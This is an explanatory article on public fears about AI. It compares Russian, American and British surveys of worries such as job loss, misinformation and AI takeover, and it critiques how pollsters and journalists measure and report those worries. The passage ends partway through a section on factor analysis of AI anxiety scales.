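# Public fears about AI: subjugation, job loss, the pace of change, the replacement of teachers, and the evidence behind each

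## What a fear about AI is and how it is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that normally requires human thought, such as translating a letter, writing a computer program or spotting a tumour on a scan. Many people are afraid of it, for different reasons. Some expect machines to take power over humanity. Others expect to lose their jobs, to see daily life change faster than they can follow, or to see software replace teachers. Many worry more about people using AI to cheat, deceive and spy than about the machines themselves.

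Most of the AI systems people worry about today are generative. A developer trains a model on vast amounts of text, images and code, and the model produces new text, images or code on request. A chatbot answers one message at a time, while an *AI agent* carries out a task over many steps with little human direction. For example, if a shop owner asks for a website, the agent writes the code, runs it, reads the error messages and fixes problems until the site works. People already use these systems for real work, though the systems still sometimes make false statements in fluent prose.

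### Fear, concern, likelihood and restrictions

"Americans fear AI" can mean at least four things. *Fear* in the strict sense is an emotion. *Concern* is how much a person says, in a survey, that a possible event worries them. *Judged likelihood* is how probable a person thinks the event is. *Support for restrictions* is a political preference, which people can hold without feeling afraid.

In a YouGov (2026) poll of 1,099 US adults, 23% selected "scared" from a list of feelings about AI, 47% selected "concerned", 64% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, and 75% wanted more regulation. A news report could present any of these figures as the share of Americans who fear AI, so readers could conclude that the share was anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters.

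Some of this gap between concern and judged likelihood is rational. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) adapts its definition of risk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which combines how probable an event is with how bad it would be. A person can therefore reasonably worry about an event they think is unlikely, just as someone who puts the chance of a house fire at one in a thousand still buys a smoke alarm. A person can also be certain that AI will write most advertisements and not mind.

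Some of the gap is harder to explain that way. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies. People in a Pittsburgh survey put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three, on average, and most Americans did not expect to survive such a war. Yet they seldom worried about it. About 77% supported a mutual freeze on nuclear arms, but most wrote no letters, signed no petitions and joined no organisations. A review of newer research on nuclear weapons (Kause et al., 2026) still sorts people's reactions into beliefs, feelings and actions.

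Psychologists disagree about how closely worry is related to perceived likelihood. Sjöberg (1998), in *Worry and Risk Perception*, found only a weak correlation, even when both questions concerned the same hazard. *Determinants of priority for risk reduction* compared 122 members of a risk-analysis society with 150 non-experts. It found that probability judgments had a large effect on worry, and that worry largely explained how much people wanted someone to act. Even if the link is that strong, a poll question about worry does not measure how likely people think the hazard is.

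Experts' top concerns also differ from the risks they rate most severe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth among top concerns but twentieth by severity. The two rankings are not fully comparable, because experts rated severity only in their own fields but chose their top concerns from the whole list. One explanation the study offers is salience, or how present a danger is in people's minds. *Why Do We Worry When Scientists Say There Is No Risk?* treats salience as a third component of perceived risk, alongside probability and severity, because alarm about a hazard can change even when the other two do not.

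The name of a measure is a poor guide to what the pollster asked. The Russian polling centre VCIOM publishes a "digital phobia index", but according to TASS's *Study reveals top five digital fears of Russians*, it tracks how likely people think various online problems are, not how much they fear them. The headline of Lenta.ru's *В России испугались потери контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026) says that people in Russia "got frightened" of losing control of AI. Most of the 1,800 adults surveyed considered such worries justified, but that doesn't mean they were worried themselves.

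Even answers to a direct question about concern can be reported in different ways. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) gave people seven answers, from "not at all concerned" to "extremely concerned", and asked separately whether they supported the further development of AI. Anyone reporting the results has to decide which answers count as "concerned", and the second-lowest is already "a little bit concerned". Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* instead uses a question about whether the growing use of AI makes people feel more concerned than excited, so a person whose excitement fades can move into the "more concerned" group without becoming more worried.

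### Three ways to find out what people fear

A *closed question* comes with a list of answers. It is easy to ask and its answers are easy to count, but people will pick answers they would never have brought up themselves. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll taken after the 2008 US presidential election that asked which one issue had mattered most to people's vote. Of those given a list of five issues, 58% chose the economy, compared with 35% of those who answered in their own words. Only 8% of those given the list named an issue that wasn't on it, compared with 43% of those who answered freely. A survey that lists job loss, takeover and privacy will likewise mostly find those fears.

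Naming a specific danger also raises the concern that people report. In an earlier poll, YouGov found that 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, but that higher percentages were concerned about several specific causes of it, including AI. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone who worries that AI will end humanity also worries that humanity will end. People also agree readily with poll statements. Android Central reported a poll under a headline that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day, yet 61% in the same poll called it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. The two beliefs are compatible, since a fairly stupid system could still do enormous damage, but a simpler explanation is that many people will call almost any statement "somewhat likely".

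Pew Research Center (2019) found that people answer more accurately when they must say yes or no to each item on a list than when they tick all that apply. YouGov asked people to tick all the feelings that applied, so its figure of 23% for "scared" may well be too low.

An *open question* lets people answer in their own words, without prompting. Their answers reflect whatever is on their minds, which depends heavily on the news. *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War* examined about 200 poll questions that Americans had answered since 1944 about whether they expected another world war. Expectations rose with each crisis and fell when things looked calm. Those questions named the danger, and recent events presumably influence answers more when a question doesn't. Earlier questions in the same survey can also influence answers, since people tend to repeat ideas from them when they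 reach an open question.

Many people also skip open-ended questions. Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* reports that between 3% and just over 50% of the Center's panel skip them, depending on the question. A person who doesn't mention a fear may not have it, may not have thought of it, or may not have felt like typing.

The remaining method is to collect posts and articles, rather than question people, and calculate the *media share* of a fear, the proportion that mention it. Samuel, Khanna and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence Phobia!*, used language models and other software to look for themes and emotions in news headlines, nearly 70,000 of them according to Rutgers University's *AI-Phobia and Fear Sentiment Propagation by AI News*. The method is fast and can cover years for which no survey exists.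 But journalists write the headlines, and a small number of heavy users write a large part of the posts. If forty websites reprint one agency story, it counts forty times. An article ridiculing the idea of an AI takeover also counts as a mention of it, unless the software detects the tone.

Researchers can combine media analysis with a survey to check whether readers share the fears that are common in the press. *Practice vs. Panic*, a study by the Russian research company ROMIR and the HSE School of Communications, used both methods, and 81.2% of its survey respondents had also taken part in the previous wave.

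### One invented poll, three headlines

Suppose a pollster asks 100 people about an AI takeover, meaning that AI systems gain lasting power over humans. The numbers here are invented.

| Question | Result | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|
| What, if anything, worries you about AI? (open) | 3 mention a takeover | "Hardly anyone worries about an AI takeover" |
| Are you concerned about an AI takeover? (closed) | 60 say yes | "Most people fear an AI takeover" |
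| Do you think an AI takeover is likely? (closed) | 20 say yes | "Only one in five expects an AI takeover" |

The number in each headline is correct, and all three come from the same 100 people. Only 20 people in the whole group think a takeover is likely, so at least 40 of the 60 who are concerned about one do not. At least 57 of the 60 did not bring it up themselves. An accurate summary would be that most people say a takeover concerns them, few expect one, and almost none bring it up themselves.

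Real polls produce the same pattern. Jain, in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 US voters called human extinction from AI likely, while 6% put AI among their two most important issues. The title's "don't care" overstates the result, because a voter can care a good deal about an issue and still rank two others above it.

### Samples, margins and sponsors

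A pollster questions a sample and generalises to everyone else. This works when chance decides who gets into the sample, and the *margin of error* then shows how far the result might stray by bad luck alone. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,320 US adults from a randomly recruited panel. The formula gives a margin of error of 2.7 percentage points when *p* is one half, where the margin is widest. The published margin is 3.48 points because the answers are weighted. Some groups are too small in any sample, so pollsters count their members' answers more heavily, which reduces precision. Annenberg's "design effect" of 1.67 means that the 1,320 weighted answers give about the same precision as 790 unweighted ones. For half the sample, the margin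 grows to about 5 points.

Changes over time are even less certain, since both polls have a margin of error. The share of Americans expecting AI to harm the country fell by 2.4 points between Annenberg's two waves, but the true change could lie anywhere from a fall of 7.2 points to a rise of 2.4. Headline writers often ignore this uncertainty. Lenta.ru's *Переживающих из-за развития ИИ россиян стало больше* (2026) says in its headline that more Russians now worry about AI, based on a survey of 3,000 people by the job site SuperJob. The share who were not afraid did fall, from 55% to 49%, but the share who found it hard to say rose by 5 points, to 38%. If the only other possible answer was "afraid", the share who chose it rose from about 12% to about 13%, which is well within the margin of error.

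The margin of error covers only chance differences between the sample and the population, so it doesn't correct for a method that recruits an unrepresentative sample. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard talk about AI and human extinction, whose median estimate of the risk rose from 50% before the talk to 70% afterwards. The result is informative about how a talk can affect its audience, but it would be worthless as an estimate of public opinion at any sample size, because people who attend such a talk are not typical. Li and colleagues recruited their 960 participants through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take studies for pay. That suits testing a questionnaire, which was their purpose, better than estimating national opinion.

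A survey's sponsor can also influence what it finds. *Россияне больше всего боятся зависимости от ИИ* (Jin, 2026) reports a survey by MWS AI, an AI company, in which only 9% of Russians feared losing work to AI and far more feared becoming dependent on it. Eleven days earlier, *Нейросети пугают сильнее* (Орлова, 2026) had reported job loss as Russians' greatest AI worry. Both surveys may be honest, but a sponsor chooses the questions, the possible answers, the people to survey and the results to publicize, and even honest choices can add up to a convenient finding. A company that sells AI benefits from news that few people fear losing their jobs to it. It is reasonable to want the full questionnaire before believing the 9% figure, and to want the same for surveys by job sites or campaign groups.

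### Evidence, extrapolation and speculation

All these tools measure people. Judging whether a fear is sound requires examining what people are afraid of. Most fears about AI are chains of several claims, some much better supported than others, so it is useful to assess each step separately and give it one of three labels. *Evidence* is an observation or measurement of the feared harm, or of one step towards it. *Extrapolation* is a claim that a measured trend will continue or spread. *Speculation* is a claim about a step that nobody has observed or measured.

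A hypothetical fear that chatbots will wreck the courts can combine evidence, extrapolation and speculation. There is evidence that chatbots sometimes invent legal precedents, and Li and colleagues include such a case, modelled on a reported incident, among their test scenarios. The claim that more and more people will take legal advice from chatbots is extrapolation. The share of Russians using AI rose from 27.3% to 39.2% between ROMIR's two surveys, but the claim extends that trend into the future and to legal advice in particular. The claim that judges will receive so many fictitious filings that ordinary people can no longer get a fair hearing is speculation. A newspaper story about invented precedents supports the first claim but not the last.

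A chain of events is also less probable than it seems. If each of three steps has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a chance of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. But sceptics tend to forget that several chains may lead to the same bad outcome, so showing that one is doubtful still leaves the others to check.

A fear is speculative, in the sense used here, if nobody has yet observed the harm, though it may still prove true. Nuclear war between two nuclear powers is an example. The weapons exist, two of them have destroyed cities, and hostile governments have come close to war. No such exchange has happened, but hardly anyone thinks it impossible. A fear can stop being speculative overnight. The label also doesn't determine how much caution is wise, because waiting to observe an irreversible harm defeats the purpose of caution.

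How common a fear is doesn't show whether it is justified, either. Lloyd's Register Foundation, which runs a worldwide poll on risk, compared how much people worry about various harms with how often they experience them and found considerable gaps. YouGov also asked Americans whether they or anyone they knew had lost a job, hours or pay because of AI. The answers are a partial exception because they report events, but they are weak evidence, since people who lose their jobs often can't tell whether AI was the reason or only the explanation their employer gave.

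## Which fears are discussed most and which worry people most

The fears that people write about most are often not the ones that worry them most. HSE University in Moscow and the research company ROMIR have twice measured, in Russia and at about the same time, each fear's share of media coverage, how much it worries people and how likely they think it is. They published the results in HSE and ROMIR (2024), *Информационные технологии в восприятии россиян* ("Information Technologies as Perceived by Russians"), and in a 2025 report of the same name. In the 2025 report, an AI uprising was the third most common theme in Russian posts and articles about technological fears. Yet when the researchers asked people about 28 scenarios, only two worried fewer people than robots subjugating humanity.

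### How the Russian study worked

For the media part, the researchers searched Brand Analytics, a system that collects social media posts and online news, using three kinds of query: direct mentions of technological achievements, particular claims that come up in discussions of new technology, and verbs people use to write about it. In 2024 they gathered about 1 million texts by 470,000 authors, and roughly a quarter of the texts were duplicates. The 2025 collection covers February 2024 to February 2025 and contains 1.1 million texts by 460,000 authors.

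After removing irrelevant texts, the researchers used their own program, TellScope, to find the most common themes. It runs on Gemma, a Google language model that anyone can download. The researchers then grouped and filtered the themes and checked a random sample of texts by hand. This procedure is sensible, but neither report gives an error rate, so readers can't tell how often the model misclassified jokes as fears.

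HSE and ROMIR then turned these themes into scenarios and presented them to 2,500 people in an online survey. Drawing the themes from what Russians were already writing about partly answers the usual objection to closed questions. The sample is a bigger problem, because all the respondents were aged 18 to 65 and relatively advanced IT users. The results therefore describe confident internet users better than they describe Russians in general.

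Respondents rated their concern about each scenario on a five-point scale, and HSE and ROMIR counted the top two answers as concerned. They counted respondents as judging a scenario likely if they called it "definitely possible" or "rather possible". Someone who puts the chance of a robot takeover at 2% can still call it possible, so the likelihood percentages probably overstate how many people expect each event.

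In 2024, 29.6% of respondents were worried about robots subjugating humanity and 26.4% were not. The remaining 44% chose the middle of the scale or gave no opinion, so a low figure for concern doesn't mean that everyone else is calm.

The 2025 wave appears to be the latest. HSE published another AI survey in 2026, but it seems to be a separate project. CNews reported its finding that 58% of Russians accept responsibility for the consequences of using AI.

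### What Russians write about

Job loss was the leading theme in both 2024 and 2025. In 2024 the loss of professions had a media share of 36.3%, followed by the loss of human creativity (12.8%), threats to life (8.3%), AI getting out of control (7.3%) and the replacement of teachers (6.2%). An AI uprising had a share of 3.8%. In 2025 the effect of automation on the labour market came first with 29.6%, ahead of threats to life (18.7%) and an AI uprising (13.7%).

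The share of texts about an uprising more than tripled in a year, but some of that increase may reflect a change in counting rather than more writing about the theme. The 2024 shares add up to 100% and the 2025 shares to about 200%, presumably because each text counted towards a single theme in 2024 and towards two, on average, in 2025.

Halving the 2025 figures wouldn't fix this, because the list of themes also changed. "Introduction of technology into educational institutions", with 7.9%, took the place of "replacement of teachers". AI replacing doctors, an AI arms race and distrust of AI as a source of information were new themes. HSE and ROMIR also published some changes in the number of texts, which give a different impression from the shares. Texts about AI getting out of control fell by 49%.

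The 2025 shares also don't match the total of 1.1 million publications. HSE and ROMIR counted 30,041 publications about AI replacing doctors, which is 2.7% of that total, but the report gives the theme a share of 9.9%. The published counts for four other new themes are off by a similar factor, so the shares seem to be based on about 310,000 texts. The report doesn't explain how the researchers got from 1.1 million to that number.

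Job loss's lead is also uncertain. According to the 2024 report, at most 20% of what Russians write about losing a profession concerns modern technology. The rest presumably concerns ordinary reasons, such as a shrinking industry. The report doesn't make clear whether the 36.3% includes those texts. If it does, that figure greatly exaggerates how much Russians write about losing work to machines.

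Still, the ranking within each year is more reliable than any comparison between the years, and job loss is far ahead in both. In 2025, themes about technology competing with people for work appeared in a combined 50.5% of publications. The theme "threat to life" could refer to a faulty surgical robot as easily as to extermination, since the 2025 report elsewhere labels it "safety for life and health".

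### What worries Russians

The table shows ten of the 28 scenarios from the 2025 survey, in order of concern.

| Scenario | Concern (%) | Judged likelihood (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters use leaked bank data to take people's money | 60.6 | 63.0 |
| People spend less time talking face to face | 55.0 | 54.2 |
| Overuse of AI destroys critical thinking | 50.4 | 43.5 |
| Other people's professions disappear | 43.1 | 48.0 |
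| AI takes control of weapons | 40.3 | 29.6 |
| AI makes it possible to watch every aspect of people's lives | 39.4 | 53.8 |
| AI replaces teachers | 36.4 | 36.0 |
| AI subjugates humanity | 29.9 | 27.8 |
| Technology replaces the respondent or their relatives at work | 29.1 | 32.4 |
| New technology appears too fast for most people to master | 26.6 | 51.8 |

How much the media discuss a fear is a poor guide to how many people worry about it. Texts about reduced human contact made up 0.2% of the total in 2025, but 55.0% of respondents were worried about it. In 2024, the disappearance of professions had nearly six times the media share of the replacement of teachers, but almost the same proportion of people worried about each (41.4% and 41.1%).

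The gap may be partly due to how the researchers collected the texts, because they searched for discussions of new technology. A pensioner who posts a warning about a caller pretending to be from the bank may not mention technology, so the search would miss the post even though it describes the survey's top worry. News value probably matters too, since an article about a robot uprising attracts readers who have already seen hundreds of warnings about bank fraud.

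Judged likelihood is a much better guide to concern. Across all 28 scenarios, the percentages for concern and likelihood have a correlation of about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Because this correlation compares scenarios rather than people, it doesn't show that the individuals who worried about a scenario were the ones who thought it possible, a link that Sjöberg found to be weak.

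The clearest exception is the pace of change. About half of respondents thought that new technology might appear too fast for most people to master, but only about a quarter were concerned about it, the lowest level of concern for any scenario. By contrast, more people worried about AI control of weapons than called it possible, which is reasonable if they think it would be disastrous.

HSE and ROMIR say fraud and data theft lead the list because Russians fear the scenarios closest to them personally. That can't fully explain the ranking, since few things are more personal than losing your job, and that scenario is second from the bottom. Likelihood explains the difference better. 63.0% of people thought bank-data fraud was possible, but only 32.4% thought technology could replace them or their relatives at work. Many Russians probably know someone who has lost money to a scammer.

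People's concern about data also shows in their behaviour, though less strongly than in their survey answers. In 2025, 55.7% of respondents took at least one measure to protect their personal data. The most common measure, taken by 28.2%, was refusing to use services that ask for such data. Some of them may have refused for reasons other than privacy, such as not wanting to fill in forms.

Several of these scenarios have little to do with AI. The question about leaked bank data doesn't mention it, and criminals stole bank details long before chatbots existed. A fear about information technology isn't necessarily a fear about AI, even if Russians now use the two terms almost as synonyms, as HSE and ROMIR argue. Among the 12 scenarios that the researchers classed under AI, the loss of critical thinking came first, followed by harm to pupils' intellectual and emotional development (49.9%) and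 the disappearance of other people's professions, while subjugation came last.

As in YouGov's poll about the end of the human race, specific dangers drew more concern than a general question. When asked how far technology had spread into daily life, 24.3% of respondents said they were worried, a lower figure than for any of the 28 scenarios. People can be comfortable with technology as a whole and still worry about specific harms, such as theft from their bank account.

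#### Two mistakes to avoid when citing the study

The summary of the 2025 report presents a measure of concern as a measure of expectation and uses it to support a reassuring conclusion. It says that 43.1% of Russians *expect* some professions to disappear, and that they see this as natural technological change and not as a threat. In the detailed results, 43.1% is the share who are *worried* about professions disappearing, while 48.0% think it possible.

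Until HSE and ROMIR clear up a discrepancy in their reports, their figures don't show whether Russians have come to see an AI takeover as more or less likely. One page of the 2024 report gives 32.6% as the share who thought that AI, robots or technology in general could threaten humanity's existence. Another page gives 37.3% for that scenario and 32.6% for a "robot revolution" in which AI subjugates humanity. The 2025 report then states that the figure for the robot revolution rose by 4.8 points to 27.8%, which would put the 2024 figure at 23.0%. A fall of 4.8 points from 32.6% would also give 27.8%, so someone may have typed a plus instead of a minus.

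Lenta.ru reported that 60% of Russians surveyed in November 2026 called the threat of losing control over AI justified, whereas 30.7% of the 2025 HSE and ROMIR respondents were concerned that AI would escape its creators' control. Opinion may well have changed between the polls, but the questions differ too much to tell. The newer poll asked whether the threat was justified, not whether people were concerned themselves. It also offered no middle answer, and only about 10% of people found it hard to say. In the 2024 wave of the HSE and ROMIR study, about 43% took neither side on this scenario. Removing the middle answer would raise the figure even if nobody had changed their mind.

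### Two American rankings

The largest recent ranking of AI fears comes from Anthropic (2026), which develops the chatbot Claude. The company commissioned the pollster YouGov to survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms, marked those that personally concerned them, and rated how worried they were on a five-point scale.

The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking* reports that job loss was the most common fear, shared by 64% of Americans. Cognitive dependency, which means relying on AI so much that people can no longer think for themselves, worried 56%, and misinformation worried 52%. Criminal use of AI and surveillance were also among the most common worries. A rogue AI that destroys civilisation came last, at 27%.

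With a sample this large, the margin of error is only 0.6 points, so chance can't explain the order of the top three. The definition of "worried" matters more. Anthropic counted anyone who chose one of the top four of five answers, from "somewhat worried" up, while HSE and ROMIR counted only the top two. This makes the order of the fears easier to compare than their levels. The figures of 64% and 43.1% therefore don't show that Americans worry more than Russians about vanishing jobs, although VCIOM's own comparison did find that Russians are more enthusiastic about AI.

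Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see AI, and some of the survey's results are convenient for it. A company that might one day build a dangerous system could be glad to report that rogue AI is the least common fear. But much of the survey is unflattering. Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, and 71% wanted the government involved in its development and regulation. Anthropic also stated its definition of "worried", so readers can decide how much to discount the figures.

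The other American ranking is much smaller and has a different winner. For Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes psychological research and tools for better decisions, Travis M., in *Study Report*, describes a survey of 403 people in October 2025. The team searched the internet for worries about AI and chose 16 of them. Participants saw a definition of each one and rated their concern from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). The team then ranked the worries by their average score:

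1. misinformation, including deepfakes
2. scams and the manipulation of individuals
3. authoritarian control
4. the elimination of jobs
5. concentration of power
6. autonomous weapons
7. handing over more and more control to AI
8. ideological bias
9. plagiarism of human work
10. bias and discrimination
11. inequality
12. people using AI secretly
13. superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in every field
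14. low-quality AI content
15. relationships with AI
16. suffering of AI systems themselves

Many neighbouring items on this list have overlapping error ranges, so their order is uncertain. The top three scored clearly higher than everything from fifth place down, and AI suffering scored clearly lower than everything else. Job loss, in fourth place, has a range that overlaps with that of at least one of the top three, so another sample of 403 people could easily put it third.

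### Why job loss leads one list and misinformation the other

The two rankings are more alike than they seem. Cognitive dependency, second on Anthropic's list, wasn't among Clearer Thinking's 16 concerns. Without it, the most common worries on Anthropic's list are job loss, misinformation, criminal use and surveillance. Clearer Thinking's top four are nearly the same: misinformation, scams, authoritarian control and job loss. The main difference to explain is job loss, which comes first on Anthropic's list and fourth on Clearer Thinking's.

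One possible reason is that Anthropic counted how many people were worried at all, while Clearer Thinking averaged how worried they were. In an invented example, 100 people rate two fears from 0 to 4. For job loss, 64 people give a 1 and the others a 0. For misinformation, 52 people give a 3 and the others a 0. More people worry about job loss (64 to 52), but misinformation has the higher average score (1.56 to 0.64). A mild fear shared by many people would therefore rank higher by Anthropic's method than by Clearer Thinking's, and a strong fear held by fewer people would rank lower. Whether this happened is unclear without the full distribution of answers from both surveys.

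The wording probably matters as well. Clearer Thinking defined job loss as the large-scale replacement of human labour by automated AI systems, which some people would welcome, at least if they kept their income. The definitions of misinformation and authoritarian control include obvious harms. The first mentions undermining public trust and democratic processes, and the second mentions suppressing freedoms on a massive scale.

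Clearer Thinking tested whether longer descriptions with vivid examples affected people's answers. Half of the participants read only the short definitions, and the other half also read longer descriptions with examples, such as scammers who cloned a child's voice to get money from a parent. The longer descriptions raised average concern by 0.14 points on a scale from 0 to 4, which could easily be chance. This is good evidence that vivid examples don't change the answers much. It doesn't show whether the short definitions biased the ranking, because both groups read them.

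People's answers may also depend on whether they are thinking of themselves or of others. Anthropic asked which harms *personally* concerned people, and most workers can picture losing their own job. Clearer Thinking's top three are mostly harms to society. In the same study, 55% of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society and only 35% about its effects on their own lives. The Russian results give reason to doubt this explanation. Far more respondents worried about other people's professions than about their own or their relatives' jobs, so job loss, too, may be mostly a worry about other people.

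The choice of items affects every such ranking. Travis M. notes that several worries became more prominent while the survey was under way, including the energy and water use of data centres and the economic damage that a burst AI investment bubble could cause. These worries were not on the survey's list, so they could not appear in its ranking.

An open question would avoid this problem. The closest recent equivalent is a study by Anthropic, which used its own interviewing software to question 81,000 Claude users around the world. According to Anthropic, job loss and cognitive dependency were among the top fears in that study too, which suggests that they don't lead the survey merely because they were on a list. But people who avoid AI, whom the study left out, might well have named other fears.

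### Where the three studies agree

The table compares six fears across the Russian study and the two American ones. The surveys word their questions differently, so the matches are rough.

| Fear | HSE and ROMIR, 2025 (% concerned) | Anthropic (% at least somewhat worried) | Clearer Thinking (rank out of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 43.1 (others), 29.1 (own or relatives') | 64 | 4 |
| Loss of thinking skills | 50.4 | 56 | not included |
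| False information | 51.1 | 52 | 1 |
| Scams and crime | 60.6 (bank-data fraud) | among the most common | 2 |
| Surveillance | 39.4 | among the most common | 3 |
| AI takeover or rogue AI | 29.9 | 27 | 13 |

The most consistent result across all three studies is that a machine takeover, or something close to it, worries people less than most other items on the list. The studies come from two countries, use different scales and have very different samples and sponsors, so a quirk of one questionnaire is unlikely to explain the result.

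A risk can rank low even when people worry about it a good deal, because they worry even more about others. More than a quarter of Americans in Anthropic's survey were at least somewhat worried about rogue AI, and in Clearer Thinking's study the average score for superintelligence was above 2 ("somewhat concerned").

False information is a common worry in both countries. It ranks first in one American survey and third in the other, and about half of the Russian respondents were concerned that they would no longer be able to trust photos, videos or phone calls. Of the six fears, job loss varies most in rank. It is the main fear Russians write about and ranks first in the largest American survey, but in the Russian survey it falls from the middle of the list to nearly the bottom when people are asked about their own job instead of other people's professions.

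## How researchers group the fears

The surveys described so far ranked fears one at a time, but researchers have also sorted them into groups. The groups differ because the researchers started from different questions. Some asked which hope each fear grows out of, others asked which fears trouble the same people, and others asked which features of a job make people dread seeing a machine do it. Two valid schemes can therefore place the same fear in different groups, one with unemployment and the other with loneliness.

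### Fears paired with hopes

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 fictional and non-fictional works and identifies four hopes people have for intelligent machines, each paired with a fear of how that hope could go wrong.

| Hope | Paired fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: AI gives people much longer lives | Inhumanity: people lose their identity and become more machine than human |
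| Ease: AI frees people from work | Obsolescence: nobody needs people's work any more |
| Gratification: AI fulfils people's desires | Alienation: people no longer need each other |
| Dominance: AI gives its owners power over others | Uprising: AI turns against its owners |

In each pair, whether the hope or the fear comes true depends on whether people keep control. An accountant who uses a program for her dullest tasks and goes home at three has gained ease. If her employer buys the same program and dismisses her, she is obsolete. The program does the same work in both cases, but in the second her employer decides what happens to the time it saves. Dominance also depends on control, because a powerful weapon is an advantage only while its owner can direct it. This is why Cave and Dihal think the hopeful visions "contain inherent instabilities". A more capable machine makes the hope more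 attractive, but it also makes losing control more harmful.

A collection of stories shows which fears writers find worth imagining, but not how many people share them or how likely the events are. Fiction writers, like journalists, also favour dramatic events such as a robot rebellion over gradual changes such as falling demand for bookkeepers. The pairs come from English-language Western works, so they may not suit other cultures.

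### How the British public reacted

In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal tried the scheme on 1,078 members of an online panel in the UK, several years before today's chatbots. They weighted the answers to match the population. The 85% who had heard of AI read eight short statements in random order, one for each hope and fear. The researchers didn't tell them that the statements formed pairs.

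Respondents said whether they had come across each idea before and how likely they thought it was to come true. They also rated their feelings from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). The researchers counted ratings of 1 to 3 as concerned and 8 to 10 as excited.

| Statement | Had heard of it (%) | Concerned (%) | Excited (%) | Thought it likely (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | 53 | 13 | 29 | 48 |
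| Obsolescence | 55 | 51 | 8 | 35 |
| Dominance | 30 | 34 | 17 | 42 |
| Uprising | 44 | 45 | 7 | 30 |
| Gratification | 16 | 30 | 11 | 18 |
| Alienation | 20 | 51 | 8 | 18 |
| Immortality | 19 | 21 | 25 | 19 |
| Inhumanity | 13 | 38 | 8 | 12 |

Cave and colleagues see some support in these results for pairing each hope with a fear. People were about equally familiar with the hope and the fear in each pair, and two of the four hopes worried more people than they excited. The gratification statement described a "perfect friend" who is always there to listen, yet nearly three times as many people were concerned by it as were excited. The researchers suggest that many people see a hope and its paired fear as the same scenario, and react to that scenario however it is worded.

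That claim seems too strong. Ease and obsolescence are the clearest case of one scenario described in two ways, and the share of people concerned rose from 13% under the first description to 51% under the second. Recognition is also weak evidence. Alienation (20%) is closer to immortality (19%) than to its partner, gratification (16%), and uprising is 14 points higher than dominance. A better test would check whether people who worry about obsolescence also react in a particular way to ease, which the published results don't show.

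The survey didn't test the role of control either. It found that 61.8% of respondents felt unable to influence how AI develops, which fits the theory, but it didn't report whether those people were more afraid than the others.

Two of the statements are easy to misquote. The obsolescence statement was that AI might make people over-reliant on machines and replace humans in "jobs, relationships and socialising". The researchers meant it to be mainly about work and call this wording an oversight. Because the statement covered more than work, 51% is not the share of Britons who worried about losing jobs to AI. The uprising statement was only that computers might become "more powerful than us". A person can dislike that idea without picturing machines ruling over people, so 45% does not measure fear of subjugation either.

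The survey also gives little sign that people got their fears from fiction. When 622 respondents described AI in their own words, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned a film, a series or fiction in general. However, people can absorb ideas from a film like *The Terminator* without naming it.

### Fears that rise and fall together

Psychologists usually start with a questionnaire that asks people how far they agree with many statements about AI. They then look for statements whose answers rise and fall together. If people who strongly agree with one statement also tend to agree with five others, and people who reject it tend to reject those five, the psychologists treat all six as signs of one underlying fear. They call that fear a *factor* and the method *factor analysis*.

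In the simplest version, with all answers put on a common scale, a person's answer to question *i* is

answer*ᵢ* = λ*ᵢ* × *F* + *e*ᵢ

where *F* is how strongly the person has the underlying fear, λ*ᵢ* (the "loading") is how closely question *i* tracks it, and *e*ᵢ is everything peculiar to that question. If the peculiarities are unrelated to each other and to *F*, the correlation between two questions is simply the product of their loadings. Two questions with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should have a correlation of 0.56. Researchers work backwards from the correlations they observe to a small number of factors that would produce them.

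Li and Huang (2020), in *Dimensions of artificial intelligence anxiety based on the integrated fear acquisition theory*, found eight factors in anxiety about AI, which fell in pairs under four broader factors. They interpret the four as pathways by which people acquire a fear of AI. The idea comes from research on phobias. A person may come to fear dogs after being bitten, seeing someone else bitten or hearing warnings, and some fears may need no learning at all.

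A review by Alsudays (2026), *Dimensions of artificial intelligence anxiety among employees in the age of innovation*, lists the eight factors, merged with those of another scale. The eight are privacy violation, biased behaviour, job replacement, learning, existential risk, artificial consciousness, lack of transparency and violation of ethics.

The other scale is by Wang and Wang, from 2019, and researchers have since translated it into several languages. It contains 21 statements in four groups, as *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism*, a study of music students, describes:

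- learning to use AI (8 statements)
- job replacement (6)
- "sociotechnical blindness" (4)
- "AI configuration" (3)

Li and Huang's model has separate factors for privacy and bias, but this one has neither. The two models don't necessarily contradict each other, because a scale can detect only the fears its items cover. This scale has no items on the pace of change or the replacement of teachers, so it could not have produced a factor for either.

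#### What the factors mean

Researchers use mathematics to find which answers go together, then have to name each group themselves. The names "learning" and "job replacement" are clear enough, but the other two have caused a lot of confusion among people who use the scale.

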